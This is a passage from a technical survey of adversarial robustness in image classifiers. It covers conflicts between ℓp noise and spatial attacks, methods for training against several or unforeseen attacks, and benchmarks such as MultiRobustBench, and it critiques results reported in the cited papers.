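A similar conflict arises between $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations and shifts. The result assumes that the features form a grid like the pixels of an image, and that the strong feature has a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance $1/\alpha^2$. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them helps the attacker only by moving the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, $N=7\times7=49$.

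A classifier can avoid this attack by ignoring all $N$ positions, but it then relies on weak features, which the noise can reverse. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands the noise but may not find that feature after a shift. The theorem gives a lower bound on the average error of

$$\tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac1{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The proof again makes inputs with opposite labels look alike. One random move hides the strong feature among the weak ones, making the input almost indistinguishable from one whose features are all weak. Reversing the argument gives a second move that makes the strong feature look as though it came from the opposite label. The match is only approximate, so the bound falls short of ½. At $N=49$ the correction is about 0.14 times an unspecified constant, so we can't tell from the formula alone how severe the conflict is for three-pixel shifts.

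### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for photographs

The theorem depends on the attack sizes. If the $\ell_\infty$ limit in the example with 10,000 weak features is cut from 0.06 to 0.015 and the $\ell_1$ limit stays at 2, the attacker can only halve the mean of each weak feature. The classifier that adds them up then has a union error of about 7%. The conflict almost disappears, although the data and the types of attack are the same.

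The theorem also depends on the attacks destroying information, so that nothing in the attacked input reveals which label it had. If people can still read a handwritten digit after either attack, the information is still there, and some classifier could in principle recover it. A network's failure on such digits would have to come from its design, its training or a lack of data.

Tramèr and Boneh point out that their data are much simpler than real data, so the theorem need not be evidence that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial statistical patterns that share some properties with the weak and strong features. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't test it.

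### MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2019

Their experiments compared networks trained against one attack with networks trained against several. One method of training against several attacks used only the altered version of each image with the highest loss, and the other used the altered versions from every attack.

| Data and attacks | Accuracy of each specialist under its own attack | Union accuracy, highest-loss version | Union accuracy, all versions |
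|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, $\ell_1$ 10, $\ell_2$ 2 | 91.1%, 78.5%, 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| MNIST: $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, rotations and shifts | 91.4%, 94.6% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10: $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, $\ell_1$ 2000/255 | 71.0%, 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10: $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, rotations and shifts | 71.0%, about 83% | 65.7% | 65.2% |

With the better training method, union accuracy was five to eight points below the weakest specialist in three of the four cases. In the fourth, MNIST with three kinds of noise, it was more than 19 points below. Clean accuracy hardly fell. On CIFAR-10 with two kinds of noise, the network trained on the highest-loss versions had a clean accuracy of 91.2%, between the specialists' 92.0% and 90.8%.

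The poor MNIST result came partly from PGD's weak search for attacks. The $\ell_\infty$ specialist had learned filters that respond only to pixels brighter than 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and $\ell_\infty$ noise up to 0.3 cannot make a black pixel bright enough to trigger the filters. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can, by concentrating the perturbation on a few pixels. But the filter's gradient is zero while a pixel is black, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to brighten.

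Researchers call this gradient masking. Under $\ell_2$ noise, the $\ell_\infty$ specialist kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but only 14.0% against an attack that uses the model's predictions but not its gradients. The $\ell_2$ specialist scored 74.7% against PGD, so a tester who relied on PGD would have preferred the $\ell_\infty$ specialist, which had never trained on $\ell_2$ noise.

The networks trained on all three kinds of noise learned the same filters. Their training loss looked low under PGD, so training rewarded hiding gradients as well as real robustness. A defender can win the single-attack game in much the same way when the attack procedure is weak, but here the weak attack was part of the defender's own training procedure.

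Two CIFAR-10 results suggest that the attacks conflict less on photographs than in the theorem. The networks trained on several attacks reached 100% accuracy on their attacked training images, so they were large enough to fit all the attacks at once, but they failed on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised the training images because they learned no features that were robust to both attacks.

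The other result concerns rotations and shifts, which leave black areas at the edges of a CIFAR-10 image. A simple rule could send images with these areas to the rotation specialist and the rest to the noise specialist. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 77%, compared with 73.0% for the better of the two trained networks. Adversarial training didn't find this rule. The rule would remove the conflict for average error, but not necessarily for union error, because it could still fail on different images under each attack.

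### Which attack to train against

Most training methods for several attacks can be written as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{T\in K}w_T\,L_T(\theta,x,y)\Big],$$

where $L_T$ is the loss on an input after attack $T$, and the weights $w_T$ add up to 1. The methods differ in how they set the weights.

**Average.** Every attack gets the same weight. This minimises the average loss, and the defender has to run every attack on every image.

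With **random choice**, the defender picks one attack at random for each batch of images and trains only against that attack. If all attacks are equally likely, the expected gradient is the same as when averaging over them, so the defender pursues the same aim with less computation but noisier gradients. With three attacks that take equally long, this cuts the time spent on attacks by two thirds.

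The **maximum** strategy puts all the weight for each image on the attack with the highest loss. This targets union error. It takes as much compute as the average, because the defender has to run every attack to find the worst one.

**Learned weights.** The weights are the same for all images but follow the losses during training. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, which treats the weights as the attacker's move, takes this approach. Suppose the average losses under attacks A and B are 1.5 and 1.4, and the attacker chooses weights to maximise

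$$1.5w_A+1.4w_B-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big[\big(w_A-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(w_B-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

The best weight on A is $\tfrac12+0.05/\gamma$, capped at 1. At $\gamma=0.5$, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. A large $\gamma$ brings both weights close to ½, as in average training. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 or less, all the weight goes to A, so training targets worst-type error. Maximum training would instead use A for some images and B for others.

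Croce and Hein proposed **error-weighted sampling** in 2022. The defender trains on one attack at a time and chooses each with probability proportional to the model's recent robust error against it. If the error is 60% under $\ell_\infty$ noise and 40% under $\ell_1$ noise, the defender trains on $\ell_\infty$ noise 60% of the time. They use only these two norms because, as in their earlier work on certificates, robustness at both extremes gives some protection against the norms in between.

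In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter instead combine the attacks inside the search, using a method called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, the attacker tries one move for each norm from the current altered input, projects each result back into that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next step starts from there, so the search can follow an $\ell_\infty$ move with an $\ell_1$ move. Every point it keeps lies in one of the balls, and so in the merged attack space.

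The moves differ because each norm has its own steepest direction. The $\ell_\infty$ step changes every pixel by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ step follows the gradient, and the $\ell_1$ step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. Changing one pixel at a time is very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an $\ell_1$ attack that changes a chosen percentage of the pixels at each step.

MSD can also save computation. With three norms and ten steps, maximum training needs 30 gradients per image. MSD needs only ten, because the three moves at each step start from the same point and can share its gradient. It also needs 30 evaluations of the loss to compare the results. However, the search is greedy, so the move that raises the loss most at one step may lead away from the point with the highest loss overall.

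Maini and colleagues compared MSD with the results of Tramèr and Boneh, but the comparison may favour MSD. They ran their attacks without random restarts, saying that the earlier paper doesn't mention any. The published version of that paper reports 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. More restarts find more mistakes, so the two sets of networks probably didn't face equally strong attacks.

RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a term to the loss instead of changing the weights. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes RAMP as aligning the scores that a network gives to an image under different norms. If an $\ell_1$ attack and an $\ell_\infty$ attack on the same cat image lead to very different scores, the added term raises the loss even if the network answers "cat" both times.

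### Attacks as players in a bargaining game

So far the attacks have been moves available to one attacker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation or Competition*, treat each attack as a player that wants the defender to become robust against it. The players bargain over the next training step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_{k}\beta_k\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y),\qquad \beta_k\ge0,\quad\sum_k\beta_k=1.$$

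Here $\delta_k$ is the change that attack $k$ makes, and $\eta$ is now the learning rate. Any set of weights $\beta_k$ is a possible agreement, but if one player gets all the weight, the players have failed to agree. In these terms, average training is a compromise with equal weights, while maximum training and MSD always produce a disagreement.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that a player dominates the game if it gets all the weight at every step. They study this in a linear classifier on data with one strong feature and many weak ones, similar to the data in the theorem about mutually exclusive attacks. $\ell_\infty$ noise with limit $\varepsilon_\infty$ can lower the score of the correct label by up to $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$. If the classifier's weights are spread evenly over $d$ features and $\|w\|_2=1$, this is $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt d$, whereas $\ell_2$ noise can lower the score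 by at most $\varepsilon_2$. When the input has many dimensions, the $\ell_\infty$ attack can therefore produce the highest loss every time, even with a small limit. Their theorem gives conditions for this, including $\varepsilon_\infty\ge 2\varepsilon_1/d$ and $\varepsilon_\infty\ge\varepsilon_2\sqrt{2/d}$.

The proof appears to use an $\ell_1$ attack that is too weak. This attack spreads the change over all features in proportion to their weights, but the strongest $\ell_1$ attack on a linear classifier puts the whole change on the feature with the largest weight. Suppose the strong feature has weight 0.6 and each of 100 weak features has weight 0.08. With $\varepsilon_\infty=0.02\varepsilon_1$, the $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the score by $0.172\varepsilon_1$. The spread-out $\ell_1$ attack lowers it by only about $0.116\varepsilon_1$, but the concentrated one lowers it by $0.6\varepsilon_1$.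 So with the strongest $\ell_1$ attack, the $\ell_\infty$ player would not dominate here.

When the $\ell_\infty$ player dominates and its limit exceeds the mean of the weak features, training never converges. The weights on those features keep changing sign, as Balcan and colleagues found with a single attack, and the other two players do not affect this cycle.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues claim more broadly that, for linear models with smooth and strongly convex losses, every player's loss rises over time if one player dominates throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the small learning rate they assume. An ordinary gradient step of that size lowers the loss whose gradient it follows, so the dominant player's loss should fall, at least if that loss is a fixed function of the weights. They also prove that average training lowers the overall loss in this setting, but acknowledge that maximum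 training and MSD work better in deep networks.

Their remedy, AdaptiveBudget, changes the attack limits for each batch of images by comparing the sizes of the gradients that the three attacks produce. If these are 3, 2 and 1, it multiplies the limit of the first attack by 1.5, keeps the second and halves the third. This makes the strongest attack stronger at first. The network should then learn to resist that attack, so the attack's gradient shrinks and another attack becomes the strongest. They report that AdaptiveBudget improved the overall robust accuracy of average training, maximum training and MSD on three data sets.

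The bargaining game adds less theory than readers might expect from its name. In game theory, each player in a bargaining problem has a utility for every possible agreement, and a solution rule picks one agreement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define utilities, but their convergence theorems use only losses and weights, and AdaptiveBudget does not compute a bargaining solution. Their diagnosis that one attack can dominate training is more useful.

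### Union accuracy in 2026

Recent results depend heavily on the data, the network and the attack limits. The table shows four of these results, all measured with AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 is a collection of photographs sorted into 100 classes.

| Method | Data and network | Limits for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Best earlier method in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
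| S²O with RAMP | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 87.1% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| S²O with RAMP | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 74.9% | 37.5% | 37.1% |
| Robust CurveMoE | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 58.3% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Robust CurveMoE | ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 75, 2, 4/255 | 73.6% | 39.7% | 37.5% |

Jin and colleagues' method, S²O, penalises correlations between the network's weights. Adding it to RAMP raised union accuracy by 0.8 points at the smaller limits and 0.4 points at the larger ones. These gains are small, and the published comparison doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

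In both CIFAR-10 tests, a single attack accounts for nearly all the failures. At the smaller limits, accuracy was 59.9% both under $\ell_1$ noise alone and under all three attacks. At the larger limits, it was 37.6% under $\ell_2$ noise alone and 37.5% under all three. A method can therefore score well in these tests mainly by improving accuracy under the hardest attack.

Training only on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise also has a weakness that shows at the larger $\ell_2$ limit. In the same comparison, the method of Croce and Hein had an accuracy of 41.0% under $\ell_\infty$ noise and 52.9% under $\ell_1$ noise, but only 25.5% under $\ell_2$ noise. For a linear classifier, withstanding both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise would guarantee an $\ell_2$ radius of $\sqrt{12\times8/255}\approx0.61$, far below the limit of 1.5. This formula is only a rough guide for a deep network. At the smaller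 limits it gives a radius of about 0.31, but the method had 64.1% accuracy under $\ell_2$ noise of 0.5.

The choice of error measure makes a large difference on CIFAR-100, where Robust CurveMoE's average accuracy over the three attacks is 28.2%, ten percentage points above its union accuracy.

### Keeping the specialists

Instead of making one set of parameters serve every attack from the start, a defender can train specialists and combine them. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train a separate copy of a network for each task, for instance one on $\ell_\infty$ noise and one on $\ell_2$ noise. A global network keeps a running average of their parameters:

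$$\theta_g\leftarrow0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2\big).$$

After an initial period, the copies restart from $\theta_g$ at regular intervals. This stops them from drifting so far apart that their average no longer works. The defender deploys only the global network, so running it takes no more compute than running an ordinary one.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, keep several specialists in the final model. They train one network on $\ell_1$ noise and another on $\ell_\infty$ noise, then train a curve connecting the two in parameter space. Networks near each end of the curve are better against that end's attack, while networks partway along are better against $\ell_2$ noise. For each of its three most sensitive layers, the final model has four versions, called experts, taken from different points on the curve. A small router picks one expert at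 each of these layers for each input.

Using five such layers instead of three raised union accuracy further, to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and 42.9% on ImageNet-100. Union accuracy was slightly lower with seven layers than with five.

A router is meant to identify the attack type, which the defender in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem does not know. The theorem covers every classifier, including one with a router, so routing can help only if the attack type can still be identified from the altered input. The attacker can also attack the router. Zhang and Wang tested an $\ell_\infty$ attack that pushes the input towards the $\ell_1$ expert and makes that expert fail, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.6%.

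That is lower than the reported union accuracy of 18.2%, even though the new attack stays within the same $\ell_\infty$ limit. If both tests used the same images, the true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, which is below the 15.9% of the best earlier method. AutoAttack had missed these failures. The earlier methods have no router to attack, though a search tailored to them might lower their scores too. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the new attack was 38.2%, slightly below the reported 39.7% but above the earlier method's 37.5%.

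The choice of experts affects accuracy under the attack on the router. Zhang and Wang accepted as experts only networks on the curve whose accuracy under their worst attack was within two points of the best. Relaxing the limit to ten points raised the ImageNet-100 model's accuracy under ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 42.0% to 47.5%, but lowered its accuracy under the router attack from 38.2% to 15.7%.

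### One attack type at many strengths

A defender may also know the type of attack but not its strength. For union error, this is the same as the single-attack game at the greatest strength, because the largest ball contains all the others. But defending against the strongest attack conflicts with accuracy under weaker attacks and on unaltered images.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured this for $\ell_\infty$ noise on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. A network trained with a limit of 1/255 had 93.1% clean accuracy but only 20.5% under PGD at 8/255. Training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 84.1% and raised accuracy under the same attack to 43.1%.

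Their own network takes the attack limit as an additional input and uses it to rescale its internal features, which adds 4.6% more parameters. During training, the defender picks a limit at random, attacks the images within that limit and gives the network the same number. When given the correct limit, the network reached 93.9% accuracy on clean images and 45.2% under attacks at 8/255, better than both specialists on both measures.

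Hou and Liu claim that this single network matches or surpasses a full set of specialists, but their results on Tiny-ImageNet don't support this. With a WideResNet, the single network had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

The defender also has to supply the limit, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. If the defender enters 0 for the CIFAR-10 network and the attacker uses 8/255, accuracy drops to 11.7%. Always entering 8/255 is the cautious choice, which keeps the 45.2% accuracy under the strongest attack but lowers clean accuracy to 87.4%.

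## What can a defender achieve against attacks it does not know?

A defender who knows the type of attack but not its strength can at least prepare for the strongest version. If the attacker also has types that the defender doesn't know, the defender's knowledge set $K_D$ differs from $K$, the set of attacks that can occur at test time. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues divide this mismatch into two cases:

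- With partial knowledge, the two sets have at least one attack in common. For example, the attacker may use any change that leaves a person's label for the image the same, but the defender can describe only some of these changes, such as $\ell_p$ noise.
- With no knowledge, the sets have nothing in common. For example, the defender prepares for invisible changes, but the attacker can only paste a visible patch onto the image.

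They consider partial knowledge more realistic for image classification, because attackers can go on using the attacks that everyone knows.

The labels "no knowledge" and "partial knowledge" don't measure how badly prepared the defender is. A defender who knows only $\ell_2$ noise up to 0.50 formally has no knowledge if the attacker uses only $\ell_2$ noise up to 0.51, because the two count as different attacks. A defender who knows one attack out of a thousand has partial knowledge.

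*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines "unforeseen" more narrowly: an attack space $T$ is unforeseen if it contains everything in the known space $S$ and more. For a defender who knows $\ell_\infty$ noise, spatial shifts alone are not unforeseen under this definition, but noise and shifts together are. If $T$ lies inside $S$, it adds no difficulty, because the robust error under $T$ can't exceed the robust error under $S$.

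### Why the defender needs an assumption

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) point out that a defender can't tell from training data alone which attack to prepare for. In a variant of one of their examples, two equally common inputs lie at −3, with label A, and at 3, with label B. Of the two possible attacks, one moves only the left input and the other only the right, each by up to 5.

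A boundary at 2.5 makes no errors under the first attack, and a boundary at −2.5 makes none under the second. But both attacks can move inputs to 0. An input at 0 always has label A under the first attack and label B under the second. Whichever label the classifier gives 0, it gets half the inputs wrong under one of the attacks. Choosing the label at 0 by a coin toss still leaves an expected error of at least ¼ under each attack.

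More data wouldn't help, because the unaltered inputs are the same in both cases. Training against a known attack may not help either. For example, the defender might know an attack that moves either input by up to 0.4, but both boundaries withstand that attack.

So any guarantee needs a link between the unknown attacks and what the defender has. The attack oracle of Montasser and colleagues provides one by revealing successful attacks during training. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) instead uses examples of altered data to train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates altered versions of an input, and takes what the network can generate as the attack space. Both approaches need some contact with the unknown changes before deployment, while the other links rely on assumptions.

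### A known family of attack spaces

Lechner and colleagues assume that the true attack space belongs to a family that the defender knows, such as the $\ell_2$ balls of every radius. This family is ordered because, given any two balls centered on the same input, one contains the other.

Suppose some classifier in the defender's class has zero robust error under the true attack. The defender can then look for the largest attack space in the family that some classifier withstands on every training example, and use that classifier. The true attack space is no larger, so the classifier withstands it on those examples too. On the line with inputs 0 and 1, a threshold at 0.5 works whenever the distance $r$ that the attacker can move them is below 0.5, so the defender doesn't need to know $r$ exactly.

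A classifier chosen by this simple rule may fail on new inputs. Lechner and colleagues prove that the defender can reach a low robust error on new inputs with a more elaborate method, adapted from the 2019 proof of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro for a known attack space, whenever the class has finite VC dimension $d$. Their bound on the number of training examples is proportional to $d\,2^d$ divided by the permitted error. Ignoring constants and the dependence on the confidence level, that is about a million examples for $d=10$ and a permitted error of 1%.

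The zero-error assumption is essential. Suppose $r$ is either 0.45 or 0.6. If it is 0.45, a classifier with no errors must label everything up to 0.45 as 0 and everything from 0.55 as 1. But if $r$ is 0.6, that classifier gets every input wrong, while the lowest possible error is ½. No deterministic classifier is close to the best in both cases, even though the two attack spaces are ordered. Lechner and colleagues show that a perfect attack oracle removes this obstacle by letting the defender search for the right member of the family.

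If the defender doesn't know the norm either, the family has several ordered parts, one for each norm. The defender can't just prepare for the largest attack space, because the largest ball in one norm may not contain the balls in another. The attacks on the inputs at −3 and 3 conflict in the same way, although for each attack alone, some classifier has zero error.

### Allowing the defender to abstain

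The defender can avoid this conflict by sometimes refusing to answer. Lechner and colleagues define a loss that counts a wrong label as an error, but counts abstaining as an error only when the input is unaltered.

In the example, the defender can keep both boundaries and answer only where they agree. They agree at −3 and 3, so the classifier labels unaltered inputs correctly, and it abstains at 0, where they disagree. Neither attack can push an input past both boundaries, so the loss is zero under either. The same method works for any family of finitely many ordered parts, if some classifier has zero robust error. The defender trains one classifier for each part and answers only when all of them agree.

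A more general version needs no list of attack spaces. The defender keeps every classifier in the class that fits the unaltered training data, and answers only when they all agree. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error under the true attack, the defender keeps it. Whenever all the kept classifiers agree, they agree with this one, so the answer is right even on an altered input. The only remaining drawback is that the defender may abstain on unaltered inputs. Lechner and colleagues prove that this becomes rare with enough data if the class has a finite disagreement coefficient, which limits how large the region of disagreement is when the classifiers are nearly the same.

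This result is surprisingly strong, but it depends on treating refusals as harmless. In the example, the attacker can still force the defender to abstain on half the inputs, which matters if those inputs are legitimate emails or payments. The rule would probably be useless for large neural networks, because so many different networks fit the same training images that some would disagree about almost any new image.

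### How far the attacker can move the scores

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal want the defender to answer every input, so they look for a link in the behaviour of the network itself. Let $h(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives to the labels. The variation of $h$ over an attack space $N$ is the average of the largest distance between the scores of any two permitted inputs:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

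Assume that moving the scores by a distance $c$ changes the loss by at most $\rho c$. The worst input in $S(x)$ and the worst input in $T(x)$ both lie in $T(x)$, so their scores are no further apart than the largest distance over $T(x)$. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the expected worst-case losses under the two attack spaces, then

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,V(h,T).$$

For cross-entropy with natural logarithms, $\rho=\sqrt2$. If the variation over $T$ is 0.5, the unknown attack raises the expected loss by at most about 0.71. The bound doesn't apply directly to classification error, because the 0–1 loss jumps at the decision boundary.

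The defender can't compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, so Dai and colleagues add another assumption. They suppose that there is an increasing function $s$, called an expansion function, with

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every $h$ the defender might use, where $s(v)$ goes to zero as $v$ does. The defender can then reduce the bound for the unknown attack by reducing variation over the known one. If the defender knows no attack, $S(x)$ contains only $x$, and the variation over $S$ is zero for every network. Unless the class of networks is very restricted, no expansion function can exist in that case.

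For linear scores and norm balls, an expansion function does exist. If $T(x)$ fits inside the known ball after enlarging it $c$ times, a linear map spreads the scores over $T(x)$ at most $c$ times as far. For CIFAR-10, suppose the known attack is $\ell_2$ noise up to 0.5 and the attacker also has $\ell_\infty$ noise up to 8/255. The $\ell_\infty$ ball fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74, so the variation grows by a factor of at most 3.5. (The theorem of Dai and colleagues also limits how unevenly the map stretches different directions, but this argument doesn't seem to need that.)

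There is no such theorem for deep networks. For each of two known attacks, Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks, and a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation under larger $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This is encouraging, but an expansion function has to cover every network the defender might use, and a network's scores could be nearly constant inside the known ball and change sharply just outside it.

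### Penalising variation

The bound suggests adding the variation over the known attack space to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\max_{x_1,x_2\in S(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

For norm balls, the defender finds the two inputs in the second term by running PGD on both at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

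Dai and colleagues trained networks on one kind of noise and then also let the attacker use stronger noise, small spatial shifts and colour changes. The table shows accuracy first without the penalty and then with it. ImageNette is a collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Data and network | Known attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under known attack | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$ | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
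| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | $\ell_\infty$ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 85.9% → 72.7% | 49.9% → 49.9% | 1.1% → 14.7% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$ | 88.9% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 83.1% | 0.0% → 6.8% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | $\ell_\infty$ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 25.7% → 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$ | 60.9% → 51.5% | 36.0% → 38.3% | 0.4% → 3.1% |

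The penalty raised union accuracy in every case and helped most against spatial shifts. In the first row, accuracy against an attacker who could choose between the known noise and shifts rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy each time, by up to 13 points.

The union accuracies are still very low. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a union accuracy of about 10% on ten equally common classes, since no attack can change its output. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 are only slightly better, and the one trained on ImageNette with $\ell_2$ noise is worse.

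### Training on visual similarity

Instead of changing the training objective, a defender can choose a known attack space large enough to cover most of the unknown ones. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, would ideally use every change that a person can't see. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximate it with a learned distance called LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network:

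$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of the activations from all the layers, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. The attack space is the set of images with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$. Projecting onto this set is difficult, so the paper's strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective when $d(x,x')$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of LPA to alter the training images.

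To check the distance against human vision, they showed people an original image and an altered one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths. When the activations came from AlexNet, an older image classifier, the average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated strongly with how often people noticed the change ($r=0.94$). However, this result compares averages for whole attacks, and an attacker can look for individual images where the distance and human vision disagree.

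The next table compares ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The union covers $\ell_\infty$ noise, $\ell_2$ noise, spatial shifts and colour changes. The last two rows are from Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, who combined PAT with the variation penalty.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise | Union accuracy | Accuracy under LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
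| Worst of the four attacks for each image | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, distance from the network itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet, limit 1 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet, limit 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| The same with the variation penalty | 85.1% | 31.4% | 24.9% | 29.7% |

The two PAT networks that Laidlaw and colleagues trained used none of the four attacks in training, yet their union accuracies of 21.9% and 27.8% at least matched that of the network trained on all four. Their training also took about a quarter of the time. With the smaller limit of 0.5 and no variation penalty, however, PAT gave almost no protection against the union. On ImageNet-100, PAT reached 32.5% union accuracy over five attack types, compared with 12.3% for training on $\ell_2$ noise.

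Dai and colleagues question whether these attacks are unforeseen, since the LPIPS attack space contains a large part of them. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar overlap, with nearly every ImageNet-100 image vulnerable to $\ell_2$ noise or spatial shifts also vulnerable to LPA. PAT therefore works mostly by enlarging the set of known attacks. It offers no comparable reason to expect protection from visible changes, such as patches, which can lie outside the LPIPS limit.

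PAT is also weak against the attack it trains on. LPA reduced the best PAT network to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The variation penalty helped considerably against LPA, and the network in the last row of the table is probably the best compromise among these networks. That network's accuracy under LPA is higher than its union accuracy, so either some of the four simpler attacks exceed the LPIPS limit of 0.5 used in the test, or LPA failed to find some errors within that limit.

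### Scoring defences on 180 attacks

All these tests used only a few attacks. Kang and colleagues had already proposed a broader set in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), including simulated snow and fog, elastic distortion, and changes to an image in its compressed JPEG form. To score a defence on one attack type, they added up its accuracies at several attack strengths and divided by the same sum for specialist models trained on that attack.

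This score gives most weight to weak attacks. If specialists reach 90% accuracy at a low attack strength and 10% at a high one, a defence that reaches 80% and 0% still scores 80 out of 100.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues divide first and then combine the results. They call the result for each attack a competitiveness ratio and report both the average and the lowest over all attacks, where $\mathrm{acc}^*(T)$ is the specialists' accuracy:

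$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{T\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(M;T)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(T)},\qquad
\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\,\min_{T\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(M;T)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(T)}.$$

In the example with two strengths, the ratios are about 89 and 0, so the average is 44 and the worst is 0.

The evaluation covered 16 CIFAR-10 models and nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for 180 attacks in total, with clean accuracy counted as one more case. The types were $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise, spatial shifts, elastic distortion, colour changes, two kinds of JPEG attack and LPIPS attacks. No model had been trained on all of these types, so every result is for a defender with partial or no knowledge of the attacks.

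A network trained on three kinds of noise with extra data had the best average ratio, 67.76, and a clean accuracy of 88.9%. A network trained only on $\ell_2$ noise, but with a million extra synthetic images, came second with 65.44.

PAT with the variation penalty had the best worst-case ratio, at only 3.30. PAT alone had 3.04, and a method by Jin and Rinard that trains on random changes instead of attacks had 2.47. All three had a clean accuracy of about 72%.

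On the attack where the network did worst relative to the specialists, its accuracy was 3.3% of theirs. The figure of 3.30 is this ratio, not a robust accuracy. If the specialists got 50% of images right, the network got about 1.7% right. A classifier that always gives the same label would have a ratio of at least 10 on every attack, so it would come first on the worst-case leaderboard. Dai and colleagues likewise note that every defence did worse than random guessing on its worst attack.

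Some of the difficulty comes from the strength of the attacks rather than their type. The test includes $\ell_\infty$ noise up to 25.5/255, about three times the limit used in training the networks on $\ell_\infty$ noise. But elastic distortion and spatial shifts were generally the hardest types. Averaged over the 20 strengths, no model had a ratio above 38.48 for elastic distortion or 50.35 for spatial shifts.

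### The stability constant

A defender would also like accuracy to fall gradually when an attack differs only slightly from a known one. Dai and colleagues measure this with a stability constant. They take the specialists' error on an attack, $s(T)$, as its difficulty, and compare each known attack $T_1$ with every test attack $T_2$ whose difficulty is within three percentage points. The constant is the largest value of

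$$\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(M;T_1)-\mathrm{acc}(M;T_2)|}{|s(T_1)-s(T_2)|}.$$
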